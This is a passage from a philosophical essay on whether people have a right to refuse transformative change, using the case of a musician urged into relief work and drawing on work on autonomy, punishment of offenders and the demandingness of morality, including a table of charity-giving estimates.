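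Wright answers that people are fallible and biased when they judge what would make someone else more autonomous, and that they do better to respect general rights. This fits Ana's case well, because her friend would be judging what is good for her by imagining someone she hasn't yet become, and he also needs recruits.

But Wright thinks such arguments protect people only when they don't know they are acting wrongly, and this has an odd result. Ana is protected while she sincerely disagrees with her friend. Suppose he convinces her that she has a duty to go, and she stays anyway because she can't bear to stop playing. She would then lose that protection, and he could start pressuring her because his arguments had convinced her. It seems more plausible that she would still be protected.

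Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the right to do wrong*, denies that autonomy requires such rights. People can develop their characters by choosing among permitted options, so long as some are morally better than others. They can also make themselves who they are by choosing among options that are morally equal but differ in other ways. This is convincing for the lottery winner, who can shape his life by choosing between a hospital and a school even if he must give something away. It is less convincing for Ana. If she has a duty to do relief work for the rest of her working life, she may choose between running a warehouse and interpreting for doctors, but in neither job could she go on being the person she has been. Bolinger's argument requires enough variety among the permitted options, and a duty to live a transformed life might remove the variety that matters most to her. Bolinger could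 answer that this is a good reason to doubt that anyone has such a duty.

Bolinger argues that people feel there is a right to do wrong because they are rightly cautious about interfering. Wrongly interfering is a different and worse risk than wrongly holding back. It is riskier still when it would transform the person, because the mistake is hard to undo and she may never notice it if she comes to approve of the change. But wrongly holding back is also terrible when other people's lives depend on the choice. Caution therefore protects the rude man in the railway carriage better than it protects Ana, who would be safer with a real claim against interference.

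Even if Ana has a right to refuse, it can't rule out everything that Silver counts as compelling. A columnist may call the lottery winner mean without violating his rights. If Ana has a duty to go, it would be strange if her friend wronged her merely by mentioning it. He may say that he thinks she ought to go and explain why. But he would violate her right if he acted as though he were entitled to make her go, for instance by turning her other friends against her until she agreed. Taken literally, the title *Don't Tell Me to Change* goes further than Silver's cases support.

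### When refusing also changes a person

A woman with an unwanted pregnancy may change a great deal if she has the child. The philosopher Joona Räsänen has argued that abortion is a transformative experience too, and that consent to it may therefore be less stable than people assume. *Can unpredictability undermine consent?* (2025), a BMJ blog post by a teacher of medical law, replies that the law already deals with organ donation, high-risk surgery and refusals of treatment at the end of life, and doesn't treat their unpredictability as a barrier to autonomy.

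That is a good answer about consent, but Räsänen's premise causes a separate problem for Silver. If both options would transform the woman, she can't affirm who she has been by choosing either, so she would have no way to exercise the right Silver defends. Ana might be in a milder version of this position. Before her friend spoke to her, she was a musician. Now, if she stays, she will be a musician who said no to saving lives. After ten years of earthquakes on the news, she might be bitter about it, or much more serious about music because of what she gave up for it.

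Silver can reply that the right protects a refusal and doesn't guarantee that the person will stay the same. Someone who declines to move house has no right to a street that never changes. If staying changes Ana, the change will come from a life she chose by her own values, whereas her friend is asking her to take up a life he has chosen for her. This reply works for Ana but not for the pregnant woman, who has no way of carrying on as before. Silver would do better to say that nobody may push the pregnant woman in either direction, which amounts to the single general right that he thinks there may be. But that right would no longer have anything special to do with staying as one is, which is what his proposal added to Akhlaghi's.

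### Whether it covers the right choices

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald complained that Akhlaghi's right covers some choices it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. Similar complaints apply to the right to refuse. A man might despise his neighbours' religion but never have done anything about it. His sister wants him to come to their summer party, and he refuses because he suspects that he would end up liking them and have to rethink half his opinions. Silver thinks a bully forfeits his right by violating other people's rights, but this man has violated nobody's, so he hasn't forfeited his own. The right also doesn't depend on whether a person's values are good. So it seems to protect him, and his sister seems to need a special justification for inviting him a second time. The best reply is again to narrow what the right forbids. She may not trick or threaten him into going, but she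 may invite him as often as is normal between siblings.

The right also seems to cover too little. Motherhood didn't transform Harman, so if a stranger had demanded that she have a baby for the good of humanity, the right to refuse would not have covered her, but the demand would still have been outrageous. Silver can accept this, because other rights would have protected her. He only needs to show that it is worse to demand a baby from someone whom the baby would transform, and the examples of the retreat and the religious community give some support for that.

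The right to refuse is easier to defend than Akhlaghi's right in one respect. People who try to prevent a choice often can't tell beforehand whether it would be transformative, but people who press for a change are more likely to know, because the change is often part of what they are offering. Ana's friend reassured her that she would stop missing music. He may be wrong, but after making that prediction he can't claim he had no idea he was asking her to become someone else.

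## What the right rests on and how it can be lost

Akhlaghi and Silver both think that the right to refuse rests on self-authorship, a person's part in making herself who she is through her own decisions. The right can't simply protect Ana's happiness, since her friend may be right that she would be happy as a relief worker. The two philosophers disagree about why self-authorship matters, which affects who has the right and how strong it is.

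### Self-authorship as a value or a condition

The idea that a person is part author of his own life comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Nobody is more than part author, because nobody chooses their parents or the century they are born in, but some people are hardly authors at all. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, mentions someone who stumbles into a career and never makes it her own, even in hindsight, and a cult member who follows the leader's rules to the letter. Such people may be content, but they do little to shape their lives.

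Akhlaghi values self-authorship, by which he means people deciding for themselves whether to learn what they will come to care about. He doesn't mean that every free choice, such as which sandwich Ana picks, has moral value in itself. Ana can't control how relief work would change her, but she can decide whether to find out. Akhlaghi told the University of Cambridge that it is very important for people to be able to see who they have become as the product of their own decisions. If Ana chooses to go, she can look back in ten years and see the person she has become as a result of her own choice.

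Treating self-authorship as a value explains why the right is stronger for some choices than for others, but it doesn't explain why nobody may take a choice away from someone to give them more self-authorship overall. Suppose Ana's parents had tricked her, at eighteen, into leaving a village where everyone's life was already mapped out, and that she then made a dozen large decisions for herself in the city. The trick would have given her more self-authorship over her whole life, yet most people would still say that her parents wronged her. Akhlaghi can agree, but he needs something besides the value of self-authorship to explain why.

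Silver thinks self-authorship is more than just valuable. In his view, a being with no part in making itself would have no values of its own and would merely be moved by urges, so self-authorship is a precondition for valuing anything. This helps Silver explain why people who live bad lives also have the right to refuse. Raz thought that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, which implies that the self-authorship of a man who has spent twenty years gambling has no value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's claim is too strong, but Silver doesn't need to settle the matter, because in his view the gambler has the right simply because he made himself.

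Silver's argument is also too quick. A person may need some history of self-authorship to have values of her own without needing to control every change in them, just as people need food to live but can survive a missed meal. If Ana's friend tricked her into going, Ana would still have fifteen years of her own decisions behind her and could make more afterwards. Conscripts who come home from wars they never chose plainly have values. At most, Silver can say that the particular values a forced change gave Ana would not be hers in the way that her love of music is, and even for that he needs an account of how values come to belong to someone.

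### How values come to be a person's own

Cyr's *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck* quotes a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who remove the values that compete with philosophy and give her Ann's instead. Afterwards Beth stays late to review a manuscript and enjoys it. Her present psychology is like Ann's in the relevant respect, yet many people feel that only Ann is acting on her own values. If they are right, a person's history helps determine which values are hers.

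Historical accounts of autonomy try to say what kind of history makes a desire autonomous. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, admits that nobody has a fully formed will that came from nowhere. He also denies that coherent desires are enough for autonomy, since brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out Christman's conditions. A desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

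Suppose Ana's friend gets her into the field by lying that the post will last only six weeks, and then makes it very awkward to leave. During the first year she notices that she has stopped thinking about music. On Christman's account, her new indifference is not autonomous if she fights it, practising at night and trying to care. If she thinks about it clearly and lets it happen, it is autonomous, even though she is only there because of a lie. Her friend wronged her in both cases, so his wrong can't consist only in leaving her with values that aren't her own.

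On the main rival accounts, only a person's present state matters. For the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, what matters is whether a person identifies with the desires that move her. On this view Beth is as free as Ann, since she now endorses her long days as warmly as Ann does. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, describes "normative-capacity" views, on which an autonomous person must be able to recognise and respond to the reasons that bear on her choices. Knutzen doesn't conclude that these views are the best, but thinks they better explain why autonomous people are responsible for what they do. On such a view, Ana's refusal deserves protection because she can now weigh music against saving lives. It makes no difference how she came to love music or whether she weighs the two well on this occasion. If she had to weigh them well to count as autonomous,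 her friend could treat her refusal as proof that she wasn't.

These accounts differ on what may be done to Beth next. Her sister discovers what the dean did and wants to have Beth's old values put back while she is asleep. Beth, who now loves her work, says no. If only the present counts, her refusal should have as much force as Ann's would. If only history counts, it should have very little, because the brainwashers gave her the values she is defending. Neither answer seems right. The sister shouldn't do it, but she has a much better case than she would for doing the same to Ann.

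In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Cyr proposes a compromise that fits this reaction. Cyr thinks that a person's history can't by itself remove her responsibility for what she does, but can reduce it. After the brainwashing, Beth is a little like a child, because she had no part in forming her values. She can make them her own by reflecting on them and choosing to keep them, though this takes time. Cyr writes about responsibility, but the same pattern would suit the right to refuse. Anyone who can reflect on her values now would have the right, and it would grow stronger as she did more to shape them.

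Even this may require too much reflection. Mikhail Valdman thinks that a desire's origins are irrelevant and that it becomes a person's own when she decides, after deliberating, that it is worth keeping. Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, replies that many autonomous desires have neither proper origins nor any such deliberation behind them. A woman who grew up by the sea may love it all her life without ever asking whether she should. If her family pressed her to move to a place where she would stop caring about it, it would be hard to argue that the love wasn't hers just because she had never deliberated about it.

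### People who have not yet made themselves

Silver says in a footnote that he will "bite the bullet" and accept a weaker right, or none, for the newly autonomous. But the difficulty affects everyone, since everyone starts out with values that came from other people. Cyr argues that anyone who is ever responsible for anything must have acted responsibly for a first time, from a character she had not yet shaped and so had by luck. If people needed a self-made character before their actions could count as their own, no action ever would. Mortimer (2025) reaches a similar result in *Becoming authentic*. To have an authentic self, a person must have made authentic choices, but an authentic choice is one that expresses an authentic self. Small children have neither, so it seems that nobody could ever acquire them.

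Drawing on the Japanese philosopher Yasuo Deguchi, Mortimer solves this by arguing that other people are literally part of a person's self. A child can then choose authentically by relying on the people who love her, because she expresses a self that includes them. If this is right, Ana's teachers and the musicians she plays with may belong to the self she would be affirming. This raises the awkward possibility that Ben could claim a vote in her decision. Mortimer avoids this problem by saying that how far people should rely on others depends on what they can do for themselves. An adult who leaves her decisions to others as a toddler would isn't acting authentically. Deguchi compares the individual to the head of an organisation, who listens to the departments and then makes the final decision.

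So Ana should hear Ben out, but she still decides. This usefully corrects Akhlaghi's suspicion of persuasion, because someone who talks over a large decision with people she trusts is no less its author. But we can accept this correction without thinking that other people are literally parts of Ana. Cyr's gradual account also explains how people can begin to make responsible choices, because it doesn't require the first one to come from a self-made character. Giving up that requirement seems easier to accept than counting Ana's cellist as part of Ana.

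Neither solution removes the problem for Silver, as one of Mortimer's examples shows. Hana is in her late teens. Her parents and community have always controlled her, and when she thinks about her deepest values, they seem to her like things other people put there. Later she marries, and out of fear she lets her husband and his family run her life. She has children, moves to a small town and joins a church. If she had tried to refuse the move, her refusal would have had little weight on Silver's account as a defence of who she was, because she had determined so little of it. Other people's past control over her would therefore weaken her protection against them now.

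Silver could say that other rights protect Hana, and no doubt they do, because her husband's family is frightening her into obeying. He could also say that she has a right to become the author of her life. That is probably the best reply, but it depends on what she may make of herself in the future, so it is closer to Akhlaghi's idea than to Silver's. It also explains why parents may send a six-year-old to school against her will, though nobody may force the move on Hana. School will leave the child better able to decide things for herself, whereas the move makes Hana less able to.

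### Values that injustice has shaped

Enoch's examples of adaptive preferences raise the problem for people who have been adults for decades. In the standard illustration, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that he never wanted them. The Fratellini clown's preference for clowning may have been adaptive too. Enoch points out that many supposed cases aren't like the fox's. A woman in a polygamous community may prefer being a man's third wife to staying unmarried there, which may be a sensible choice between bad options. Her preference is adaptive in the interesting sense only if she would still choose to be a third wife even if a more equal marriage were open to her.

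The hardest case is a woman who grew up where wives go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She does this willingly and without inner conflict, so Frankfurt would have to count her as autonomous, and Enoch thinks that Christman would too. Enoch finds this depressing, because her complete agreement only shows how deep the oppression goes. On his own account, her preference is not fully autonomous because it results from an unjust social order that violated her rights. If another woman gave up the same food out of love, in a place where nobody expected it of her, her preference could be fully autonomous. Even the fox's preference would be less autonomous if the fox had stopped wanting the grapes after Aesop took them away and they were rightfully the fox's.

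If Silver's right protects only what people have autonomously made of themselves, it seems to protect the hungry woman less than it protects Ana. Because others had wronged her, she would have less of her own to lose, and so an aid worker could press her harder to take up a life that would change her outlook.

Enoch offers a solution by separating two things that people call autonomy: nonalienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own life. Injustice has damaged the woman's nonalienation, but she still has sovereignty, and someone who dismisses her decision because her preferences are adaptive undermines that sovereignty as well. Enoch also observes that if someone used unjust means to turn bad preferences into good ones, the new preferences would not be fully autonomous either. So an aid worker who tricked or frightened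 the woman into a better outlook would only replace one set of values that wasn't fully her own with another.

Enoch thinks adaptive preferences deserve less respect than others, because their lack of autonomy weakens the reasons against interfering. But finding out whether a particular woman's preference is adaptive may be very hard, and the inquiry itself may be an intrusion. If her choice is the best one open to her, taking it away without changing the conditions that made it the best would harm her further.

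This argument could apply, to some extent, even to Ana. Suppose she had wanted to be a doctor until her school kept girls out of the science classes, and she came to prefer music only after that. Her friend could tell her that she loves music partly because somebody treated her unfairly. He might be right, and she might want to know. It could give her a reason to reconsider relief work, but it wouldn't entitle him to do that for her.

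For these reasons, the right to refuse seems to rest more securely on a person's authority to make the final decision than on her having already shaped her own values. Hana and the hungry woman will have to live by whatever values they end up with, so the decision is theirs even if other people formed their current values. Self-authorship would still affect how much a refusal matters. Someone who forces Ana out of music overrules her and also undoes fifteen years of her own work, and this second wrong is smaller when a person has had little chance to do such work.

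This somewhat weakens Silver's position. People should also be able to decide for themselves about many things that would never transform them, such as whether to sell a house, so the right starts to look like part of a general right to run one's own life. But transformation still affects what is at stake. Someone whose relatives bully her into selling a house can still object afterwards, whereas Ana might lose the point of view from which she could do so.

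### Commitments, conservation and caprice

Self-authorship may not be needed to explain the right. Silver considers the simpler suggestion that people have a right to see their commitments through. He cites Luca Ferrero, who argues that deciding to do something gives a person a reason to do it that also excludes some competing reasons. If Ana has decided to spend two years recording a set of quartets, she doesn't have to reopen the question whenever someone offers her a better use of the time. Since many philosophers link claim rights to reasons of this kind, her friend might wrong her by trying to get her to abandon the project.

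This explains why people are often annoyed at being pushed around, but not what is special about being pushed to change. A friend who made Ana miss the recordings for a non-transformative reason, such as helping him move house, would interfere with the same commitment. The explanation also leaves out people who have no plans. When the recordings are finished and Ana has nothing else planned, she is still a musician, and Silver thinks it would be just as wrong to force a transformation on her then. On his view, people have authority over their whole orientation towards what is valuable, and their plans are only part of that. The two explanations can also conflict. If Ana decided last night to join the relief teams, Ferrero's reason would favour going, but a right to refuse would let her change her mind this morning.

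G. A. Cohen, a Canadian political philosopher, defended a kind of conservatism about value that looks closer to what Silver wants. Cohen thought people have reason to keep existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. He had used the same pencil eraser for over forty years and would have hated to lose it, even though he could easily have bought another. Ana might feel the same way about her life. She could say that her life is good and already exists, without claiming that playing music does as much good as saving lives.

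Silver agrees that the right serves this conservative value, and that the value can give Ana a reason to use the right. But he denies that the right rests on the value, because people whose lives are hardly worth conserving have the right too. A more practical objection is that if keeping an existing good matters, it matters whether or not Ana wants to keep it. Ben could then appeal to Cohen when he tries to stop her from leaving, since her leaving would end a fine musical life. An argument that supports keeping Ana in her current life against her will can't be the basis of her right to decide whether to leave it.

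Silver notes another problem that Cohen's critics raise. If people have reason to conserve existing value, they may also have reason to conserve the value that comes into being when someone changes. A changed Ana would have friends and skills that she would want to conserve too. Others have applied Cohen's idea to human enhancement and disagree about what it implies. The philosopher John Danaher, for example, makes a conservative case for biomedical enhancement, arguing that people may need it to protect what they now value from other changes.

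The American philosopher Michael Bratman uses the term "brute shuffling" for what someone does when she abandons one plan for an incompatible one that she thinks no better. He thinks this conflicts with governing one's own life over time. Silver finds something similar in a person who is too casual about transformative experiences, even if she has no plan to abandon. If Ana joined the relief teams because a coin came up heads, she would show little regard for the person she had spent fifteen years becoming.

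That may well be a reason for Ana not to be capricious, but it doesn't protect her against her friend. He has a serious argument, with lives at stake, and changing for a good reason isn't capricious. Bratman's idea is about how a person should treat her own plans, so it may help explain what Ana owes herself, but it doesn't explain why other people should leave the decision to her.

### Losing the right by doing wrong

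Silver holds that criminals and bullies forfeit the right to refuse, and adds that learning to respect the law may require a criminal to change what he cares about. This view rests on a theory of punishment that the American philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman defends. Locking up an innocent man for a year would violate his rights, but on Wellman's theory the state can do this to a burglar without violating his, because he forfeited his claim against such treatment when he broke into people's houses.

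The theory needs limits, since a burglar doesn't lose all his rights. Hardly anyone thinks he forfeits his right not to be tortured or his right to practise his religion. So even if Wellman is right about why the state may take away the burglar's liberty, Silver needs a further argument to show that the burglar has also lost the right to keep his values.

His remark about bullies suggests one, that a bully's way of being itself violates other people's rights. But only the bully's actions do that. Suppose a foreman humiliates his apprentices because he despises weakness. His employer may warn him, watch him or dismiss him. If he then treats the apprentices decently while still privately despising weakness, they have no further claim against him, because they had a right to decent treatment but not to his good opinion. He never had a right to humiliate them, so he has probably lost only his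 protection against people who want to stop him.

Perhaps he can't stop while he still thinks as he does. His employer may then reasonably tell him to change or leave, and may send him on a course he dislikes. This concedes part of Silver's view, because a person who wrongs others can lose the right not to face such pressure. But the pressure should go no further than the wrong. If a court sends a musician to prison for fraud, and after fifteen years without an instrument she no longer cares about music, her imprisonment has destroyed something that had nothing to do with her crime. The court might say this couldn't be avoided, but it couldn't say that she forfeited her love of music by committing fraud.

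### Treating offenders with drugs

Philosophers disagree about whether offenders who lose their liberty can also lose the right to refuse drugs that alter their desires. Courts imprison people without their consent, yet many philosophers and doctors think the state may not give offenders drugs to make them less likely to reoffend, such as drugs that reduce sexual desire or aggression, without their agreement. The usual explanation is that people have a right to bodily integrity, a right against interference with their bodies. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas questioned this explanation. Offenders already lose important rights to move about and to see whom they like, and Douglas argued that it is hard to show why the right over one's body should be so much harder to lose, especially when the interference is slight and the alternative is years in prison.

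Jared Craig, among others, replied that the right at stake is to mental integrity. They argued that a drug that alters someone's motives interferes directly with his mind, while imprisonment leaves him free to think and want what he likes. This is the right emphasis, because few people object to such drugs mainly because of the injection. But prison interferes with minds as well. A man who spends ten years among violent people, seldom sees his children and has no decisions to make may come out with quite different values, and a tablet that slightly dampened his temper would have changed him less.

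It seems better to ask what the state is trying to change and whether the offender has any part in the change. Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction and always loses his struggle against it. If an offender feels the same way about his rages, a drug that calms them helps him live by values he already has. A drug that made him respect property when he had never seen any reason to would be much more like what the dean did to Beth. The moral traits that a reforming state most wants to change are also the ones Strohminger and Nichols's participants considered most central to the self.

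Forced reform of this kind might also achieve less than the state intends. Cyr discusses a religious convert who was a despicable man until a sudden experience gave him better desires. Cyr thinks the convert deserves some credit for the good he then does, but much less than someone who had worked to become good. An offender who behaved well because of a drug he never agreed to take would be in a similar position. Possible victims may reasonably reply that they care about their safety, not how much credit he deserves. That is a serious argument for preventing him from hurting people, but the state can do that by confining him.

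So a man may lose his liberty without losing his right to refuse to become someone else. The prison can make him keep its rules, offer him classes and ask him to listen to the people he robbed, and it can hold him for his full sentence if he declines. The state could offer him an earlier release if he took a drug, though his consent is weaker evidence of what he wants when the only alternative is staying in prison. Ana's friend may not do anything like this to her. He can't penalize her for refusing, because she has done nothing to lose her claim against being penalized.

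### Long sentences

Even if an offender does forfeit a right, he may not forfeit it permanently. Silver's two examples suggest different answers. He says the bully loses the right because of how he lives now, which implies that he regains it when he stops. The prisoner loses it because of a past act, which nothing he does later can change. But if reform is part of what justifies changing him, that justification should end once he has reformed.

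Jennifer Lackey and Rebecca Chan have each written about long prison sentences in relation to transformative experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lackey argues that punishment should respond to the relevant evidence. Judges know that people often change profoundly, and that prison is the sort of experience that changes them. A judge who imposes life without parole ensures that nobody will ever act on evidence of such a change. For example, a man who killed someone at nineteen may be gentle and remorseful by fifty, but he still cannot be paroled.

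Some people will reply that he is in prison for what he did at nineteen, and that he is still guilty of it at fifty. On this view the length of his sentence depends only on what he deserves, and later evidence is irrelevant. Lackey's argument won't persuade people who believe this, but they can't also defend the sentence as a means of reform. Chan also complicates the view, saying of such changes in general that someone can remain the same person in the metaphysical sense while becoming a different one in the practical sense, which depends on goals, values and ways of living. The man of fifty did commit the murder, and may rightly feel that he has to answer for it. But whether the state should treat him as a danger, or as someone who needs reform, depends on who he is now in the practical sense.

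The encyclopedia entry also applies Ullmann-Margalit's advice to make big changes less abrupt and keep a way back to prisons. Following it would mean making life in prison more like life outside and giving prisoners a real prospect of parole. Wrongful convictions strengthen the case for both. An innocent prisoner has forfeited nothing, and a court that discovers its mistake after twenty years can release her and pay her compensation, but it can't give her back what she used to care about.

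To say that Ana too had forfeited her right to refuse, her friend would have to think that a comfortable life in music already wronged the people she wasn't helping, but he has said only that they need her.

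## Whether morality can demand the change

If other people's need were enough to oblige Ana to go, her friend wouldn't have to accuse her of any wrong. The philosopher Peter Singer defended a principle of this kind in *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, which he wrote in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees.

### From one rescue to a whole life

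Singer argues that if he walked past a shallow pond where a child was drowning, he ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death. His general principle is that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He argues that it doesn't matter how far away the victim is or how many other people could help, since nobody may leave the child in the pond because other bystanders are doing nothing. A moderate version of the principle lets people stop once they would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. Singer prefers the original, stronger version, but thinks that acting on either would change our lives fundamentally. He concludes that, as things are, people ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering", which is more or less what Ana's friend wants of her.

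Garrett Cullity showed in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2009) that the problem arises even from a premise much weaker than Singer's principle, namely that people must save a life when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. Once Ana has saved one person, she can save another, whose need is no less great because she has already helped someone. Giving her own interests extra weight doesn't solve the problem. Even if she counted them a hundred times over, an evening out would matter less than a stranger's life, and she would face the same choice again the next evening.

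In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), Cullity called the result the Extreme Demand. Under this demand, Ana must keep giving time and money until there are no more lives to save, or until her share of the cost of saving one more life would be a large enough sacrifice to excuse her, not counting what she has already given.

### Where the giving stops

Suppose that Ana earns $60,000 a year after tax and gives to charities recommended by GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for cost-effective charities. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the money it directed to four programmes in 2022–2024 saved lives at average costs ranging from $3,500 per life for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets. GiveWell (2026) expects the $427 million it directed in its 2025 reporting year to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 each. GiveWell (2017) warns that such estimates are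 often "extremely rough" because they depend partly on guesses and value judgments. The table uses $5,000 per life.

| Rule | Ana stops when | Gives each year | Keeps | Lives saved in a year | In thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% Pledge | she has given a tenth | $6,000 | $54,000 | 1.2 | 36 |
| Extreme Demand, in steps of $5,000 | the next $5,000 would cost her her home | $35,000 | $25,000 | 7 | 210 |
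| Extreme Demand, in steps of $50 | the next $50 would leave her short of food or heating | $48,000 | $12,000 | 9.6 | 288 |

The first row is the promise that 11,189 people have made through Giving What We Can, an organisation that Singer's essay inspired. It stops at a fixed share of income, even if people are still dying. Ana's stopping points in the other two rows are invented, but they show why the size of the step matters. Cullity's wording refers to her share of a cost that donors meet together. If a hundred donors split the $5,000, her share is $50, and losing another $50 would very rarely excuse letting someone die, so she has to keep giving for much longer. Singer's strong principle would also have her give until her standard of living was nearly as low as the refugees', though it would let her keep her instrument in repair so that she could go on earning.

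The first row also raises a problem for her friend, because Ana could remain a musician and still save about 36 people over thirty years by giving a tenth of her income.

Cullity rejects the Extreme Demand. He argues that people sometimes have a duty to help others with goods that aren't matters of life and death. It would be wrong, for example, to refuse a small effort that would reunite a long-parted family. But nobody can have a duty to help someone do wrong, so enjoying family life can't be wrong. Because the Extreme Demand implies that it is wrong while so many people are dying, Cullity concludes that the Extreme Demand is false. The same reasoning would protect Ana if a stranger ever had a duty to lend her the fare to an audition. Cullity also imagines a nightmare world where he meets dying people wherever he goes. Even there, he thinks, he could spend his mornings saving lives and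 his afternoons on a life of his own. *Requirement* (2004), a chapter of his book, describes his view as "not puritanical" but still demanding.

Koltonski (2022), in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, finds a mistake in this argument. Suppose someone in a clean suit is about to rescue a drowning man. It would be wrong of him to walk away to keep his suit clean, but if a second person saves the man, the first may stay dry. His interest in a clean suit can therefore give the second person a reason to step in, even though it would be wrong for him to act on that interest before someone does. In the same way, even if the Extreme Demand is true, Ana's interest in music could give others a reason to reduce the need that makes it wrong for her to play.

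This seems right, and it leaves Cullity without a proof, though many people will still agree with him about the afternoons. But his limit on the hours Ana owes wouldn't necessarily protect her from being changed. If she spent every morning for ten years among the dying, she might come to feel that her afternoons of music were a waste.

### The demand on careers

Singer's argument applies to work as well as money. Silver says that some people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good, think moral concern should guide the choice of a career, and cites the philosopher William MacAskill as an example. But MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) ranks careers for people who already want to help, and he says it isn't about what anyone is obliged to do. The philosopher Peter Unger and a few others do argue that it is wrong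 to choose a career that doesn't help others.

MacAskill's surprising ranking of lucrative work with large donations above charity work matters to Ana. Sophie, a graduate, can work as a doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 in a lucrative job and give away two thirds. Her donations would pay for two charity workers, one to do the job she turned down and one more. If she took the charity job, she would also displace another applicant. If she would save ten lives a week and the other applicant would have saved nine, her taking the job would save only one more life a week.

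So when Ana's friend says that she would save many lives, he has to subtract those that another recruit would save in her place. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group that MacAskill helped to found, warns against taking this too far, because people who suit a job well are probably hard to replace. It suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. If the relief organisation told Ana that it had three other good candidates, then by taking the job she would be giving up who she is for a small gain in lives saved.

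Carbonell (2013), in *What We Know and What We Owe*, starts from the opposite principle, which she calls Life Path Freedom, that nobody is morally required to pursue the morally best career or way of life open to them. The principle is modest, since people may still have very good reasons to choose the best path and may have a duty to choose a minimally decent one. If it is true, Ana's friend can't show that Ana has to go just by showing that relief work is better than music. But Carbonell offers no formal argument for the principle and thinks that strict consequentialists would reject it, so it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Singer's strong principle.

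Carbonell focuses mainly on people who have already started on a path. Roz, a surgeon, repairs a rare heart defect in children better than anyone else in her region, and would like to leave to study French literature. Carbonell thinks that Roz's expertise gives her a duty that she wouldn't have had if she had studied French from the start. She may leave blamelessly only if she has met her existing obligations and either finds a comparable replacement or moves to something that does roughly as much good, which a book on French literature probably wouldn't.

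This makes going a bigger step for Ana than her friend suggests. Ten years from now she might be the only person who could run a certain field hospital, and by Carbonell's standard she could no longer simply come home and play. Carbonell adds that such duties don't oblige anyone to acquire the expertise, and that they take full effect only after a person passes some threshold. So a three-month placement would leave Ana much freer than a career would. The duty can also give way, for instance if carrying on would ruin her mental health.

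### What a demand can take besides welfare

Ana could lose a great deal by meeting any of these demands, but Silver thinks that many demands that strike people as excessive would also change the person who met them. His examples are careers and giving so regularly and on such a scale that it alters the giver's way of life. To meet such a demand, Ana would have to give up her right to stay as she is, on top of any loss of welfare. The demand could therefore be too much even if she ended up better off.

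Silver anticipates the objection that demanding money from people also requires them to give up a right, their right over their income. He answers that people's claim to property under unjust institutions is weaker than their claim to affirm the person they have made of themselves.

On the usual view, a demand is as great as the loss of well-being it causes. If Ana would come to love relief work, her friend is asking very little of her by that measure. Van Ackeren (2018), in *How Morality Becomes Demanding*, defends a broader version, on which difficulty and a loss of options also make morality more demanding, but only because they are costly. For example, a restriction can be costly because it limits the preferences and projects that a person goes on to develop. This covers some of what Silver has in mind, since Ana would not become the musician she might have been at sixty. But she would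 develop other projects instead, and if those are worth as much to her, a cost account gives no further grounds for objecting to the demand.

McElwee, in *Cost and psychological difficulty*, argues that how hard a thing is to do counts separately from how much a person loses by doing it. Ana might find it almost unbearable to leave her quartet even if she were sure she would soon be happier. But difficulty doesn't fully capture Silver's point either. The one-week retreat that would painlessly end Ana's love of music would be easy and, on some ways of counting, would involve little loss, but she would still have a serious complaint against being sent on it.

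The British philosopher Bernard Williams made a complaint in 1973 that sounds closer to Silver's. He imagined George, who is deeply opposed to chemical weapons but is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If George refuses, someone else will do the work with far greater zeal. Consequentialism seems to imply that he should take the job. Williams thought this ignored George's integrity, meaning how his actions fit with the commitments he lives by. More generally, he thought people shouldn't have to set aside their central projects whenever the sum of everyone else's interests is larger.

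George would hate his work every day, whereas Ana, if her friend is right, would soon have new convictions and live by them. Williams can explain why leaving music would be bad for her while she still loves it. He has more trouble explaining what would be wrong ten years later, when her work and her values agree. Silver's idea explains that better.

It is less clear that a moral duty takes away anyone's right. If Ana had a duty to go, she would still have a claim against other people pressuring her, and saying that the duty ends her privilege to refuse only restates that she has the duty. Silver's point works best if the right is a claim Ana has on herself. Otherwise, a transformation can still be a reason to doubt that she has a duty, but it is one consideration among others.

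### Whether giving and moral work do change people

Silver says that careers are clearly transformative and that large donations probably are, but he offers no evidence. MacAskill describes two lives that bear on the question. Friedrich Engels, a communist, worked for years at a job he hated in a family firm to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. He made a large sacrifice but kept his convictions. Oskar Schindler ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save some 1,200 Jews. People often describe him as a profiteer whom events transformed, though MacAskill notes that accounts of his life have cast doubt on his character.

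There is better evidence that short, intense moral work changes people. In the summer of 1964, several hundred volunteers, most of them white students, went to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach. The sociologist Doug McAdam traced them about twenty years later, along with people who had been accepted but stayed home. The two groups had held similar political views when they applied, but the volunteers had since been more politically active and had more often led unconventional working and family lives.

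So one summer can change the course of a life, but those who went already cared about the cause, and the work seems to have deepened their values more than it replaced them. Ana would start with a commitment to music rather than to the cause.

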